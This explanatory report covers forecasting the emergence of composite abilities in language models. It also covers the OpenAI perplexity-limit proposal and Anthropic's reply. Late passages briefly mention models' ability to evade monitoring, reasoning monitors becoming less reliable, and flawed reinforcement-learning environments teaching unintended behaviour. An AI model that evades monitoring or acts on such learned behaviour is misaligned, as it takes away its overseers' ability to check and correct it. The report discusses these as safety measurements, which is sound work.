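| Amplification | Reliable | Within reach | Higher accuracy, mostly on few attempts |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Rare or absent | Large gains if some attempts succeed, otherwise little or none |
| Acquisition-limited | At least one is weak | Rare or absent | Little, until the model learns the missing component |

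If a model solves the whole task but appears to lack a component skill, the component test may be flawed or the model may have used a shortcut. Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. If it succeeds 5% of the time alone but 80% of the time after being given two steps, it probably struggles mainly to find or connect those steps.

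Qu tested the method with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Each composite problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Three small models received different amounts of fine-tuning and then the same reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives pass@64 before reinforcement learning, followed by single-attempt accuracy afterwards, averaged over three runs.

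| Fine-tuning | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3%, 17% | 2%, 23% | 9%, 40% |
| F and G | 0%, 0% | 0%, 48% | 0%, 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18%, 45% | 63%, 98% | 7%, 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 53%, 87% |

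The fourth row shows why mastering every component was not enough. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. A hundred combined examples were enough to produce some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then made these much more common.

Gemma's training records explain why it seems to be an exception. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could mean as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts. Qu's test had only 150 problems, so at that rate it would record no successes about two times in three.

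The experiment gives stronger support for measuring complete solutions than for measuring components. In the third row, the models improved even though they still failed almost every test of G alone, apparently because they could use G only inside a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the results do not yet show that component accuracy improves a forecast when the forecaster already knows how often complete solutions occur. The models and tasks were also very simple.

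### The scores that post-trained models reach

A developer planning a pretraining run has no model to sample from yet. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, address this case by estimating the scores other developers have reached after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute. They combined about 5,000 existing test results with more than 2,000 new ones and fitted a logistic curve for each of six tests. Each curve marks the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with similar compute exceed.

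Taking the best score would have been less reliable. One model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model built on it scored 8%. Such an isolated result may come from training on the test questions.

The table gives the curve's values at 10²⁴ operations, roughly the compute needed to train 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens.

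| Test | 98th percentile | Typical gain from post-training | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Large | Some change |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 56% | Small | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 54% | Large | Rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53% | Small | Stable |
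| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Small | Stable |

To measure stability, Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually three months later. On the four stable tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A shortfall of 2 points would mean that 4% of new models exceeded the curve, twice the intended 2%. Averaged over all six tests, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute.

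Mathematics was much less stable. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated 98th percentile for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast of mathematical ability from pretraining compute alone can therefore quickly become outdated as training methods improve.

The checks on later models covered only amounts of compute already in the earlier data, so they do not show that the curves can predict much larger models. A developer with ordinary post-training should expect its models to score below the 98th percentile.

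### Adjusting the forecast

Forecasters should state the post-training and sampling budget they assume. For example, a forecaster could write, "After fine-tuning on 300 combined examples and reinforcement learning with 100,000 attempts, the model will solve 50–70% of these problems on one attempt with written reasoning, and 75–90% within 64 attempts." They should give a separate forecast for the pretrained model answering immediately.

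Once a pretrained checkpoint exists, the forecaster should measure how well it performs each component skill and how often it solves the complete task, including on the problems that reinforcement learning will use. It is also worth testing easier versions of the task, since success at combining two skills can help a model learn longer combinations. Fine-tuning small models, as Snell and colleagues did, can provide earlier evidence if the forecast assumes similar fine-tuning.

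If no attempt succeeds, the forecaster should report an upper limit instead of zero. After N independent failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/N. Qu's 9,600 failed attempts per model are consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, 100,000 attempts in reinforcement learning would produce about 30 successes, which might be enough for the model to start learning. The forecast should therefore include a probability that the skill emerges at all, as it should for runs that differ only in their random seeds.

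## Using a forecast to decide how to train

Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that forecasting when models' abilities to combine concepts "will be unlocked" could guide how developers build and scale future models. Even an accurate forecast has practical value only if it comes before the developer decides and if a different prediction would lead to a different choice.

### What a forecast is worth

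Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 5 units if a certain ability arrives. If the probability of that is p, doing nothing costs 5p on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

5p > 1, or p > 20%

The lead time must also be longer than the developer needs to complete the precaution. If the lead time is uncertain, p should be the probability that the ability arrives, but late enough for the developer to finish. For example, an ability might have a 30% chance of arriving and, if it does arrive, a 60% chance of leaving enough time. Then p is 18%, which is below the 20% threshold, so the precaution is not worth its cost. If the precaution would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 40%.

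A miscalibrated forecast can reverse the choice.

| Stated probability | True probability | Developer's choice | Average cost of that choice | Average cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Do nothing | 1.5 | 1 |
| 30% | 10% | Take the precaution | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 90% | Take the precaution | 1 | 4.5 |

The last forecast has the largest error but does no harm, because both probabilities are above the 20% threshold. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold, where it is hard to check. If a forecaster says 20% in twenty runs and the ability appears in four of them, the true rate could easily be 10% or 35%.

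The value of a forecasting method is how much it saves compared with the best policy that doesn't use it. For the next table, we assume that the ability appears in 30 of 100 runs.

| Policy | Precautions taken | Losses suffered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Always act | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Follow an alarm with 24 hits and 7 false alarms | 31 | 6 | 61 |
| Follow an alarm with 24 hits and 35 false alarms | 59 | 6 | 89 |
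| Follow the 7-false-alarm method, but too late to help | 31 | 30 | 181 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Without a forecast, the best policy is to act every time, at a cost of 100 units. The better alarm saves 39 units and the one with more false alarms saves 11. A developer who relied on the late alarm would do worse than one with no forecast. Howe's two alarms for induction ranked the runs equally well, but a developer who needed 500 steps to prepare a change could have used only the one that gave 975 steps of warning.

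### Four decisions

A developer who wants to rebalance a dataset has to decide before training starts, so they need to forecast the difference in performance between the two versions of the data. That difference can be more certain than either score. If a forecaster predicts 62% for the original data and 66% for the balanced version, each to within 5 points, the 4-point difference may still be reliable, because many errors, such as a wrong estimate of the final loss, would affect both predictions in the same way. The developer can estimate the difference directly by training pairs of small models that differ only in their data. The forecast should also cover what the model loses, since extra examples of rare objects take the place of other data. Some concepts are also hard to count. Wiedemer and colleagues limited their analysis to tangible objects because actions and styles are harder to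 label in images.

Before adding composite examples, a developer needs to forecast whether the model would learn the combination without them and, if not, how many it needs. The forecast can be quite imprecise. Chan's small models began to compare countries when 0.1% of their training text made such comparisons. If the same share were right for a large model, ten times too many examples would still take up only 1% of the training text, while a tenth of the right number might teach the model nothing. A developer who knows the number needed only to within a factor of ten should therefore choose the high end.

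The forecast has to come early, though. According to *Physics of Language Models*, adding two-hop examples early lets the model's internal states adapt to reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge. The paper also argues that post-training tends to sharpen existing skills instead of adding missing ones, although Yuan's experiments show that post-training can sometimes teach models to combine skills they already have. A developer who discovers the gap only at the end may have to repeat the run, which for the 8-billion-parameter models took about 40,000 hours of computing on a single high-end graphics chip. Tests on small models with artificial data need 100 to 1,000 times less computing per run.

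Developers need the most precise forecast when choosing a model's size. If a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of its parameter count. If a forecast puts the emergence point between 20 and 80 billion parameters, a model at the top of that range takes 16 times as much compute to train as one at the bottom. To keep that ratio below 2, the top of the range could be at most about 1.4 times the bottom. The standard Snell and colleagues used to judge their forecasts allowed errors equivalent to almost a threefold difference in size. Developers also need this forecast before reserving hardware, often well before training starts.

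Small tests can guide choices of design more easily than choices of size, because a developer can choose a design knowing only that it helps, but needs to know how much a larger model would help to choose its size. Canon layers, which mix information from each token with information from the three before it, had improved performance on artificial tasks in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Physics of Language Models* then tested them in ordinary pretraining, along with a related change to how the models track word order. At every combination of model size and data tested, from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, the worst model with Canon layers had a higher average score on standard tests than the best model without them. At 8 billion parameters, models with the layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU. The small tests had predicted that the layers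 would help, but not how much.

To decide when to start building a safety test, a developer needs the probability that the ability will arrive before the test is ready; the median arrival date is a poor guide. Suppose a test takes four months to build, and a forecast gives the ability a 10% chance of arriving within four months and a 50% chance within eight. A developer who starts now has a 10% chance of being late, but waiting four months, so that the test is ready at the median date, raises that chance to 50%. The early end of the forecast's interval therefore needs to be reliable, but the forecast does not need to predict accuracy closely.

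### Forecasting something the trainer can change

A forecast is more useful for choosing training data if it compares options. For example, it might give a model a 70% chance of reaching 80% accuracy with a billion tokens of two-hop examples, and a 10% chance without them. A forecast that the model will combine these skills by March may help a developer schedule a safety test, but it does not help with choosing the data. Developers can also choose the model size, learning rate and post-training. Loss is less useful for comparing options because it results from these choices, and two ways of reducing it by the same amount may teach a model different skills.

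Forecasting the effect of a change to training also requires evidence from runs with that change. For example, if a developer makes an object more frequent in the training data by repeating the same few pairings, the relation between frequency and success found in web data may no longer hold.

Howe's combined alarm for grokking (success on new examples long after memorization) lost most of its warning time for a similar reason. The signals that kept false alarms rare depended on the size of the network's parameters, and Howe had changed the training to control that size. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on other data. An alarm that seems reliable under the usual training procedure can therefore fail when a developer changes that procedure.

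Changes in training methods can also break industry-wide trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. One measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reinforcement learning and reasoning models. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have assumed that developers would keep their old methods.

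Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. If a developer removes some training data because of a forecast and the predicted ability never appears, the forecast may have been wrong or the removal may have worked. The developer can distinguish these cases by continuing a few smaller runs on the original data. Otherwise, the developer will record every successful intervention as a false alarm.

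### A checklist for forecasts

A developer should be able to find the following information in any forecast of a composite task. The example is invented.

| Item | What the forecaster should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The task, the prompt, the score from guessing and the accuracy that counts as success | 80% on 1,000 new two-hop questions with immediate answers, where guessing gives 5% |
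| Interval | The chance that the ability arrives at all, and a range for when | 85% likely to arrive, and if so, 90% likely to do so between 300 and 700 billion tokens |
| Tested range | The models and data behind the forecast, and how far it goes beyond them | Based on models with up to 1 billion parameters and applied to one with 3 billion |
| Simple baseline | How a simpler method does on the same cases | Half the error of assuming the same number of tokens as in the previous model |
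| Cases where the ability never came | The number of such runs and of false alarms | 1 false alarm in 30 runs without two-hop text |
| Blind test | Results on new runs, with the method fixed beforehand | The interval was right in 17 of 20 new runs |

A simple baseline can show that a complicated method is unnecessary. For this reason, Epoch AI compared how well straight lines and more complex curves predicted data left out of the fit. Comparisons should also be fair to the baseline. For example, a developer comparing an alarm with the training loss should use the same past runs to set both thresholds.

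Among runs in which an ability never appeared, Howe distinguishes those that would have succeeded with more training from those in which the ability could not form. An alarm in the first kind of run may be correct. Howe also required at least five failed runs in both the data used to choose an alarm and the data used to test it, because an earlier fit had used too few.

The blind test can overturn an impressive result. One of Howe's methods appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs in which the ability could not form. Howe concluded that the method had mostly detected the interventions made in the earlier runs, rather than signs that the ability was about to form. Without the new runs, a developer might have used the method to make decisions.

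### Forecasts in safety frameworks

Some leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that specify dangerous abilities in advance and how test results will affect decisions about development and release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with only basic technical training create and use biological or chemical weapons. One way to test for this is to have some novices carry out a simulated version of the main steps with the model's help and others without it, then compare their success rates. This task is composite because success depends on completing a sequence of steps, not just knowing the facts behind each one.

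Such a test measures a model that already exists. A forecast can help a developer decide when to run the next test and whether to prepare safeguards before then. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points, and the current model raises it by 7. If a forecast gives the next model a 25% chance of reaching 20 points, a developer with the costs in the earlier example should begin preparing now.

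Anthropic also uses a trend to judge whether progress is unusually fast. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company introduced its version of the index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight of its leading models, the latest being Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1 point above the line, within the usual error, but Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. A gap this large is a good reason to investigate what changed. However, an overall index cannot show which composite tasks a model has learned, so developers still need separate forecasts for the dangerous tasks.

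The time needed for safeguards can also affect when training starts. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters. A forecast that gave only a few days of warning could not have supported such a decision.

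### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss itself to decide when developers should pause. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is another way to express the average loss:

perplexity = e^(loss)

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

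*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki predicts that further transformative abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and stay within each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which Pachocki expects to become less reliable.

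Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made a broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

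Of the items on the checklist, Pachocki's forecast includes an interval but no task or accuracy threshold. Pachocki acknowledges this, writing, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale. The same gap limits forecasts of particular skills from overall loss.

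However, a general limit does not need to fill that gap. If lower loss tends to bring new abilities, limiting loss can delay dangerous ones that nobody has thought to test for. A limit on loss also accounts for improvements in efficiency, which a limit on compute would miss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. A compute limit at that level would not have affected them, even though some advanced the frontier.

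Such a limit gives less warning when loss falls faster. Pachocki published figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity on this text fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the earlier rate. At the later rate, it would take less than seven weeks, which would not leave enough time to build a safety test that takes four months.

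Decisions about training may have caused this break. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation is plausible, though gw does not claim to be certain. It would mean that neither the slow trend nor the fast one is a safe basis for predicting the next model. OpenAI's measurement also used a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the shape of the curve could partly reflect how the company measured it.

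### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5, 凤凰网 reports. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A loss limit set between those two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

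Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the loss worse without making a model less capable. If a limit covers only pretraining, developers may put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which models practise), and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

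Independent evidence supports the concern about reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), analysed 19 openly released reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. With the pretrained model's loss held constant, scores on the Epoch index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. If this pattern also held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since such a limit would give companies more reason to improve post-training.

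Loss per token also needs adjusting when comparing companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. The loss per token is 0.70 if one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 0.56 if another's divides it into 1,250. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to a limit on loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, as long as everyone used the same test text.

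Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to inspect training code and data, or train the model further to check for abilities the company had hidden.

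Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies could keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in ability. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support the proposal because it would delay some progress and create a standard that developers could improve.

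Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures could work alongside a waiting period. Landymore reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The two positions are closer than they may seem. Pachocki proposed using measurements besides perplexity and, as Larsen and colleagues note, listed progress outside pretraining as one of the proposal's problems. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but not against using loss as an early signal, since a developer can measure it long before post-training is complete. Before training their next models, both companies could make that signal more informative by choosing a set of composite tasks and recording the loss at which they expect a model to pass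 a stated accuracy on each task, both without post-training and with it.
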